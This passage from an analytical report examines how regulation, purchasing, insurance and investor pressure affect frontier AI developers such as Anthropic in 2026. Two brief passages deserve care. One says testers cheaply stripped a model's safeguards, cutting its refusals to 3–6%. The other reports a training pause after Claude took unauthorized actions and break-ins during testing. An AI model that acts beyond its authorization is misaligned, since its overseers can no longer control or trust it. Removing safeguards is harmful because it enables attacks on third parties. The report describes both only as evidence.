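| Business associate agreement | No | No | Yes, if patients' data is involved |
| AIUC-1, the insurance standard for AI agents | No | Yes, the developer's own results | No |

Public bodies in the EU can use model contract clauses, most recently updated in 2025, which follow the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants. The clauses require the supplier to document the system, manage its risks and make human oversight possible. They concern the system the public body is buying, so they would be poorly suited to finding out whether the underlying model could help someone attack a power grid.

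Before signing a large contract, the bank would normally run a pilot. It might give the model 2,000 old complaints and have employees check its replies. If 20 contain a serious mistake, the error rate is about 1%, and the bank can decide whether staff need to read every reply before it goes out.

When the contract comes up for renewal, the bank could use the disclosure laws to check whether the developer has published a weaker safety framework. Whether the bank could then credibly threaten to leave depends on how it uses the model. The delivery company DoorDash estimated that it would need up to six months to replace one model built into a larger system, but could switch most of its other uses to different models almost immediately, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

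### The documents that European customers can demand

Article 53 of the EU AI Act contains the one mandated disclosure written for business customers. It requires providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to "downstream providers", the companies that build those models into their AI systems. A bank that built its complaints assistant on Claude would normally qualify, but a bank whose staff used a ready-made chatbot would not.

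The documentation should help the customer understand what the model can and can't do, and meet its own duties under the Act. The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets out the minimum contents:

- the tasks the model is meant for, and the kinds of system it can be part of
- the acceptable-use policy, the licence, the release date and how the provider distributes the model
- how the model works with other software and hardware, and what tools a customer needs to integrate it
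- its architecture and number of parameters
- the form and maximum size of its inputs and outputs
- the type and origin of its training data, and how the provider selected it

An engineer building a product would find most of this list useful, but it wouldn't help much in judging whether the developer is careless, because it doesn't include a safety framework, dangerous-capability tests or past incidents. The provider has to record its test results in a separate file for the AI Office. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* includes a standard form that marks each item as meant for customers, the AI Office or national authorities.

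The Commission may also adopt rules on how to measure certain quantities, so that documentation from different providers is comparable. These rules would mainly cover the computing and energy used in training, and they would apply to the documentation for the authorities. Customers would therefore not get a common scale for comparing suppliers' risks.

A customer can ask for more than the minimum. Signatories of the code promise to keep the documentation up to date and to supply the further information that a customer needs to understand the model, normally within 14 days. A buyer could use this to ask about a weakness that affects its own product. A company running a complaints assistant would find it harder to argue that it needs the developer's assessment of biological weapons risks, and the provider can still protect its trade secrets.

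The documentation duty, like the Act's safety duties, took effect in August 2025 and became enforceable a year later. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A search found no enforcement action over this documentation and no study of how customers use it. Providers can share it privately, so buyers may rely on it more than outsiders can see.

Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from providing the documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. A company that downloads a smaller open model may therefore have no right to the documentation and no supplier to ask for it.

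### What buyers say and what they choose

In the first half of 2026, the research firm Futurum Group surveyed 820 people who make decisions about AI platforms. The firm's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* reports that 55% named reliability and false output as a top challenge in adopting generative AI, and 53% named privacy and security. The most common measures of success were higher productivity, at 55%, and lower costs, at 51%.

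These figures are limited evidence, partly because a language model wrote the article and no editor reviewed it, as Futurum acknowledges. Futurum also works for technology companies. The article omits the wording of the questions and whether catastrophic risk was among the possible answers. Most importantly, an obstacle to using AI is different from a reason for choosing one supplier over another. If every model sometimes invents facts, a buyer who worries a great deal about this can still choose a supplier on price.

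Prices differ enough to affect which developer a company chooses. In July, Fortune (2026) compared what developers charged for a million tokens of output, or roughly 750,000 words. Anthropic's Fable cost $50, Moonshot's Kimi K3 $15, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 $4.40 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro about $0.87. A company generating a billion tokens a month would pay $50,000 for Fable and about $870 for DeepSeek. Even if it were willing to pay double for a more careful developer, it would still choose DeepSeek for any task that both models did well enough. The comparison is rough, because a stronger model may need fewer tokens or fewer corrections to finish the same job.

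Some companies have moved work to cheaper models. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase halved its AI spending by moving more of its employees to Kimi and GLM, according to its chief executive. DoorDash gives what its technology chief calls "lower-level work" to Kimi. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, calls the risk that businesses will switch to cheaper models "existential" for developers.

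In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint investigation, which found that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems. Anyone can download open-weight models and run them on their own computers. Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the main website for open models, according to Bot Mutiny.

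The committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to run an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls daily. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operating expenses. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer anything. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) notes that spending can therefore be a poor measure of how widely companies use these models.

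Investigators chose these three companies as illustrations, and a download doesn't show that anyone used the model. The two chairmen also want the government to support American open models, which gives them a reason to stress the danger. Still, the details came largely from the companies and fit what Coinbase and DoorDash had already said publicly.

Airbnb runs its models on American servers, which greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data directly to China. Mark Montgomery, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told The Record that companies pursuing lower costs will "ignore security and safety issues". His claim is too harsh on Airbnb, which dealt with a danger to itself and its users but had much less reason to deal with dangers to everyone else.

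A company can know that an AI model's safeguards can be removed and still have no commercial reason to choose a different model. According to the committees' evidence, the newest model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, could build complete cyberattacks on its own. It initially refused about 95% of harmful requests, but for an estimated $4,400 testers could weaken its safeguards until it refused only 3% to 6%. A criminal could do the same, but a company that uses the model to sort support tickets loses nothing when a stranger removes the safeguards from another copy.

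### When customers resisted a safeguard

Before June 2026, many of Anthropic's business customers had "zero data retention", meaning Anthropic didn't store their prompts or the model's answers. Anthropic withdrew this arrangement for Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5, which it released on 9 June. For these models it kept prompts and answers for at least 30 days. If its safety systems flagged material, it could keep that material for up to two years, according to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*.

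Anthropic wanted the data for safety monitoring. An attacker can divide a job into requests that look harmless one at a time. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and, in a later one, about remote access or which security tools could detect an intruder. A system that checks each exchange and then deletes it can't connect the two. Stored records also help show when a thief is using a customer's stolen password, because activity on the account becomes unusual.

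Customers objected within days. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026) reported on 11 June that Microsoft had restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers reviewed the terms. Microsoft reportedly worried that a rival's staff could see flagged material containing customer data or company secrets. Willing writes that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because retention broke privacy rules, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. This claim is too broad, since that regulation allows companies to store data for a legitimate purpose. But a bank with strict duties of confidentiality could reasonably decide that adopting the models wasn't worth the legal work.

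The security chiefs of two buyers, Databricks and Stripe, praised the change on a June help page from Anthropic, reposted as *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*. Anthropic presumably picked their comments because they were favourable.

Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that its policy of requiring data logs would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. Competitors did not follow, and a week later OpenAI previewed a system meant to detect misuse across several conversations without giving OpenAI access to the customer's prompts, as described in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

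Anthropic gave way at the start of September, less than three months after introducing the policy. In Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the company announced a replacement that it had designed with more than 100 customers. Their industries included finance, healthcare, law and telecoms, and Anthropic had spoken to every American bank that regulators class as globally important. The customers' demands were specific:

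- They wanted to keep the data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. A new company holding their data would have meant notifying their customers and changing contracts.
- They wanted their own employees to review anything suspicious, because many work under rules about who may see legal advice, unpublished financial information or reports on drug safety.
- They wanted automated monitoring that would satisfy their regulators.

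Under the new system, Anthropic's software still looks for patterns over time, but it sends its warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read the material. The system was in public beta by 25 November, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026).

Buyers resisted a safeguard, mostly because of concerns about who would hold the data and who could read it. Anthropic says these customers generally understood why monitoring was needed. This is the company's own account, but it is plausible because banks already watch their employees for fraud and would want to know about a stolen password.

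The new system's effect on safety depends on the kind of misuse. It may work better when an outsider steals a customer's password, because the customer's staff know what normal activity looks like. It seems weaker when the customer misuses the model, since that customer receives the warning. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain whether its software could recognise an attack spread across several customers' accounts.

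During the transition, eligible customers could use the Fable models with zero data retention, while other customers stayed on the 30-day terms. For the eligible customers, Anthropic gave up the stored records it had called essential a few weeks earlier. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that filters still checked these customers' requests as they arrived and that Anthropic could withdraw the arrangement if someone abused it.

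The policy probably also cost Anthropic some revenue. Mowshowitz lists it as one reason the company grew more slowly in the third quarter, along with dislike of some of its other models and strong competition from OpenAI. He adds that Anthropic discussed the issue in its prospectus. Nobody has published an estimate of how much each factor contributed.

This is the clearest case in 2026 of customers changing what a frontier developer did. They knew about the policy because it was in their terms of service. It also affected their own legal duties, and OpenAI was preparing an alternative. A typical transparency report gives customers no comparable reason to act.

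### Whether purchasing can discipline developers

Tomei and colleagues describe a buyer's decision with a simple formula:

risk-adjusted value = expected gain − risk aversion × spread of possible outcomes

The spread is the standard deviation of the buyer's gain, and the risk-aversion number is higher for more cautious buyers. Suppose a retailer with a risk aversion of 0.5 is comparing two models. It expects to gain $10 million from model A, with a spread of $2 million, and $11 million from model B, with a spread of $3 million. Model A is worth $9 million to the retailer ($10 million minus 0.5 × $2 million) and model B $9.5 million, so it buys B. If a disclosure then shows that B's spread is $5 million, B's value falls to $8.5 million and the retailer buys A instead.

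Tomei and colleagues expect this kind of choice to reward developers that reduce their risks. These developers would attract capital, get better terms and win contracts, and competitors would copy them. Buyers, investors and insurers can compare developers only if risks are reported in a standard way, so Tomei and colleagues propose common measures, such as how much computing power a developer spends on safety work each quarter and how its models perform under deliberate attack. They don't claim that markets alone can protect the public.

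The argument's greatest weakness is that the formula measures the buyer's own expected gain and, as the paper acknowledges, leaves out harm to other people unless someone deliberately adds it. If model B were also more likely to help a terrorist cause $1 billion of damage to strangers, its value to the retailer would still be $9.5 million.

Clearer disclosures could increase AI sales across the industry. Tomei and colleagues note that buyers who know little about a technology may be too bold or too cautious, and they see uncertainty as a major barrier to AI adoption. If most companies have been too cautious, better information would lead them to buy more AI, giving developers more money to train their next models.

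The paper's historical examples don't show why a buyer would pay to prevent harm to strangers. NASA set strict requirements for the companies that built the Apollo spacecraft, but the spacecraft would carry its own astronauts. The American military, with a yearly budget of $916 billion, can shape what its suppliers make, as can Walmart and Apple. But huge buyers with clear requirements don't necessarily want more caution, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed. The paper also compares purchasing standards to the American rules for testing medical devices before sale, but under those rules a regulator can keep a device off the market even if hospitals want to buy it.

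Investors pushed BP to disclose more and manage its risks better after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, but by then the company had lost $105 billion in market value. Investors who start asking questions only after an AI catastrophe would likewise be too late to prevent it.

In the paper's defence, nobody has tried its proposal yet, because developers still don't report risks in a common format. With standard figures, a bank could easily require a minimum score, much as it now asks for a SOC 2 report. The negotiations over data retention suggest that this might work if enough customers demanded it together. Eight members of one industry group helped Anthropic define who would hold the data, who would hold the keys and when a person could look at the data. The same banks could ask for prompt notice of serious incidents, including those that harm someone else. They would need a reason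 to use their bargaining power this way, and a regulator that examined how they chose AI suppliers could give them one.

Buyers would also need to know whose model they were using. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in Cursor, on a Moonshot model, which became public only after an independent developer identified the Moonshot model. Until then, a customer comparing the safety records of Cursor's suppliers would not have known to include Moonshot. The House committees recommend a standard for recording where a model came from and an "AI bill of materials" listing the AI components in a product.

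## How large a cost would have to be to slow development

Investors, insurers and customers could each raise a frontier developer's costs, but by very different amounts. Based on Anthropic's 2026 figures, an expensive liability policy would cost about 0.15% of its revenue, more expensive capital would cost between 1% and 2%, and a modest customer boycott would cost up to 5%. Anthropic could absorb any of these and still train its next model on schedule. To cause a delay, a cost would have to be much larger, or be one the company could avoid only by waiting.

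### Three costs on one scale

Anthropic's amended prospectus gives third-quarter revenue as $16.956 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), rather than the $16.8 billion the press reported in October. Multiplying the updated figure by four gives a rough annual revenue of $67.8 billion.

The $81.3 billion raised in the listing did not include extra shares that the banks had an option to buy. After the banks used that option, Anthropic (2026) reported receiving $91.6 billion from the listing and $26 billion from a private sale of shares to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other companies. The total was $117.6 billion of new money, before fees.

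The penalties themselves are invented, since nobody has observed any of them.

| Who imposes the cost | Reported figure | Assumption | Cost per year | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers | None | $1 billion of cover at 10% of the limit | $100 million | 0.15% |
| Investors, listing only | $81.3 billion raised | Required return rises by one percentage point | $813 million | 1.2% |
| Investors, all new money | $117.6 billion raised | The same | $1.18 billion | 1.7% |
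| Customers, sales lost | $67.8 billion annualised revenue | 5% of revenue lost | $3.4 billion | 5% |
| Customers, after savings | $67.8 billion annualised revenue | The same, with a 40% gross margin | $1.36 billion | 2% |

The insurance example uses high figures, because OpenAI's reported cover was only $300 million and Trout assumed premiums of 2% to 3% rather than 10%. But if a law required Anthropic to buy $20 billion of cover at the same 10% rate, the premium would be $2 billion a year, more than the extra cost of capital. Insurance therefore ranks last mainly because developers buy so little of it.

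A company bears a higher cost of equity when it sells shares, rather than every year. Shareholders who want a higher return pay less for each share. On Rolfes's assumptions, a required return one percentage point higher would have cut the amount Anthropic raised by a tenth, or about $11.8 billion. Anthropic has already sold those shares, so investors who become worried now can only make its next share issue more expensive.

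Lenders could also charge higher interest. Forkast, a financial news site, reports that Anthropic leases chips bought with $71 billion of other companies' debt. Raising the interest rate on all of that debt by one percentage point would cost $710 million a year. But Broadcom, a chip company, backs roughly $30 billion of the safest part, so those lenders rely on Broadcom's credit instead of Anthropic's and have little reason to study Claude's safety.

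Lost sales rank first in the table, but that ranking depends on how much Anthropic could save by serving fewer customers. The 40% margin is the midpoint of the two levels Rolfes told investors to watch. At that margin, the boycott costs only slightly more than the more expensive capital. The saving might be smaller because some of Anthropic's contracts require it to pay for computing power it doesn't use. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts these fixed bills with customers who can leave at any time. On the other hand, Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on computing power under short-term contracts, and could let some of those lapse.

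A 5% boycott would reduce Anthropic's revenue by about $850 million a quarter, and the company has already coped with changes of similar size. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still grew by $5.4 billion over the same period, a pace that would make up for the boycott in about two weeks.

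Anthropic may give up a similar amount by choice. It told investors that customers it had flagged for breaking its rules or commercial terms accounted for 5% to 7% of revenue, and that stricter enforcement could slow its growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026).

### How a cost becomes a delay

The most direct way for a cost to slow training is to make the developer buy less computing power. Anthropic's commitments, almost all for computing power and the infrastructure around it, had reached $895.4 billion by early November, up from the roughly $800 billion that Mowshowitz calculated in October. EconoTimes breaks the total down:

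- $69.8 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026.
- About $447.5 billion falls due by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.
- About $213.8 billion is in deals that Anthropic can end, or that start only if certain conditions are met.

A company under pressure would probably start by cutting the last group or by not signing new contracts. It has less reason to cut computing power that it must pay for anyway. If customers leave, Anthropic can train models on some of the capacity that served them, so a boycott could at first give its researchers more computing power. They would run short later, when lower revenue made the next contracts harder to afford.

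Anthropic is a long way from the point at which added costs would slow its development. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and the share sales add $117.6 billion. A few billion dollars a year would not force it to cancel anything soon. But its commitments until 2030 average about $105 billion a year, well above its current revenue. If growth stopped, or investors refused to buy more shares, it would eventually have to cut back. Being unable to raise new money is therefore more dangerous to it than paying slightly more for that money.

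Anthropic has also paid a good deal to avoid waiting. It told investors that short-term computing power costs "significantly more" than capacity bought years ahead, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). If its $5 billion of short-term capacity cost 25% more, a figure assumed here for illustration, Anthropic paid an extra $1 billion in three months to have it sooner. Some of this capacity served customers rather than research, but a company willing to do this is unlikely to postpone a model over a $100 million insurance premium.

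A developer can also hold back a finished model. It loses sales, but this may do little to slow the next model because its own researchers can keep using the withheld one. Staff shortages can also cause delays. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April. If customers or insurers insisted on better security, they could cause a similar shift, and the company would lose work that it could not quickly replace by spending more.

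These responses make commercial sense only if waiting costs less than the penalty it avoids. Suppose Anthropic's next model would raise yearly revenue by 20%, or $13.6 billion. A six-week delay would then cost about $1.6 billion in sales, or $630 million after subtracting the direct costs of serving customers. That is more than six times the whole insurance premium in the table, so no insurance discount could justify the delay. Avoiding a year of more expensive capital or a year of the boycott would justify it. A six-month delay would cost $2.7 billion after subtracting direct costs, which is more than a year of either penalty would cost.

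This calculation probably understates the cost of waiting, since a rival could win customers who never come back. It also assumes that waiting would remove the penalty. An insurer could offer a lower premium to a developer that postponed training until its security improved, but no insurer is known to have done so.

### When a penalty only helps a rival

If a bank worried about safety moves a $100 million contract from Anthropic to OpenAI, Anthropic has less to spend on its next model and OpenAI has more. An investor who sells one developer's shares to buy another's has a similar effect. The company that loses the contract or investment may slow down without delaying the arrival of the most capable models.

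How much later they arrive depends on how far behind the next developer is:

delay at the frontier = the leader's delay or the rival's lag, whichever is shorter

Suppose the leader is three months ahead and a boycott stops its work for a year. The rival reaches the leader's current level after three months and then continues, so the frontier is delayed by three months at most. The delay is shorter if the rival uses its new customers' money to work faster. If the boycotted developer was not in the lead, the frontier need not be delayed at all. The gaps between developers are short. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Dario Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

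A cost that falls on every leading developer avoids this problem. Customers' concern about prices may come closer to imposing such a cost than their concern about safety. In a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, cited by Axios in June, 40% of those that reported on their savings from AI put them below 10%. If companies respond by buying less AI, all developers lose revenue. They also lose revenue when a company such as Airbnb uses a free Chinese model instead. Insurers' exclusions could also reduce sales for the whole industry, though there is little sign of this yet.

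Google and Meta would be harder to slow in this way, because they can pay for AI with profits from advertising. Suppose a parent company makes $100 billion a year in advertising profit and its AI unit has annual sales of $20 billion. A boycott that took 5% of those sales would cost $1 billion, or 1% of the advertising profit. Investors could not easily charge the AI unit more for capital either, since it has no shares of its own.

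If customers left Google for Anthropic over safety, Google would also recover some of the lost revenue, because it owns Anthropic shares and sells Anthropic computing power. Rijo puts Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud at about $121.3 billion.

A parent company does have more to lose in other ways. It can pay large damages, so victims have more reason to sue, and a scandal over its AI could drive people away from its main products. Courts and regulators might therefore have more influence over Google than cautious AI buyers would.

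### The government's ban on Anthropic

The American government imposed the strongest customer sanction so far when it stopped using Anthropic's products in 2026. It was a large buyer and, unlike any private customer, it could also tell its contractors not to use Claude for military work.

The dispute was over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon that its AI contracts must allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused two days later.

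President Trump said that month that he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Claude a supply-chain risk, which allowed the Pentagon to exclude it from its own systems and from its contractors' military work. Three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on separate legal powers for its two designations of the company. On 27 August, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a federal court in San Francisco ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation. Nolan adds that the court found a breach of the company's free-speech rights. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, holding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk.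 Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

The ruling also matters to other suppliers. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade association, objects that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

The direct loss was small. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Even if the Pentagon had spent all of it in one year, that would have been 0.3% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter. By comparison, an AI consultant told Axios that one corporate client had accidentally spent $500 million on Claude in a single month.

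The greater danger was that contractors and nervous private customers would leave as well. The website anintent, citing Fortune, reported that the dispute could put "billions in revenue" at risk. Anthropic's annualised revenue was only about $14 billion in February, so losing $3 billion, for example, would have cut it by more than a fifth. By the third quarter, the same loss would have been less than 5%.

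Instead, Anthropic grew quickly. Judging by its prospectus, its revenue was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter, and it reported $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third. Some consumers seem to have approved of its refusal. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, citing Axios, reports that Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the following days.

Anthropic might have grown even faster without the ban, and it warned investors that the dispute could still lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. But demand for Claude was already straining Anthropic's supply of computing power, according to Particle News. Other customers could therefore use much of the capacity that the government gave up. A boycott would hurt a developer more if it had spare computing power and no buyers waiting to use it.

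The ban also punished Anthropic for keeping limits on how people could use its models. The Pentagon learned of those limits from its contract and its talks with the company, without needing a safety framework or an incident report. A rival that wanted to avoid the same treatment would have a reason to drop its own limits. The episode helps show how much pressure a developer can withstand, but it is a poor example of disclosure making a developer more careful.

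### Why Anthropic delayed its next model

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next frontier model, though no customer had forced it to (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). It had planned to begin pretraining, the first and longest stage, in November, and now intends to start in January at the earliest. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress on safety.

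Amodei said the decision was meant to improve alignment and the security of the company's model weights, and that no particular incident had prompted it. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from work on new capabilities to safety and security, after moving dozens in earlier months (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). It had also held back the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that detect misuse, and had limited its own use of one model during further testing.

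Smaller research projects continue during the slowdown, and Amodei expects them to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Frontier progress could be delayed by most of the six weeks if Anthropic leads its rivals by more than that, but it may not be delayed at all if OpenAI or Google is level with Anthropic.

None of the reasons Amodei gave for the delay came from investors. He announced it 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when the company already had their money. Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did, so some shareholders may have been surprised. The founders hold a voting majority, so they could ignore any objections. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors did not obviously punish the decision, though other news may explain the rise.

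There is no sign that customers asked for the delay either. Rojas points out that many of Anthropic's business customers plan around regular releases, so they have a reason to prefer that the company keep to its schedule. Sellers (2026) suggested in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that Amodei's views on liability might matter most to insurers. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants developers to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obey future AI laws. But he rejects the idea that liability alone can make AI safe. Nothing links the delay to a premium, an exclusion or an underwriter's request.

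Market pressure may have had a less direct influence. Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to improve the industry through "market-like forces", and his main example was recruitment. He said that when people tell other developers they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become much more interested in it, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. These forces give Anthropic a commercial reason to be seen as careful, but he did not say that they influenced the delay.

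Politics and the company's own safety rules are more likely explanations. Amodei presented Anthropic's voluntary steps as demonstrating the principles he wants Congress to make law, including limits on models whose safety has not kept up with their abilities. Rijo reported that earlier in November the company had told investors it might "imminently" reach the point that its Responsible Scaling Policy defines as AI dramatically speeding up progress. California law requires Anthropic to follow its published framework, so a mandated document may have had some influence without any investor or customer acting on it, but Amodei did not give this as a reason.

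Anthropic had paused training before. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported in September that the company required reassigned teams to meet security conditions before returning to their usual work. That pause followed the break-ins during testing, and OpenAI had paused some work for similar reasons. In both cases, lessons from the companies' own failures seem to have mattered more than any financial penalty.

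Competition limits how far Anthropic will go alone. According to Rojas, it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on new capabilities. Amodei wants the law to require more than 60 days, so he seems willing to accept a much longer delay if Anthropic's rivals have to accept it too.
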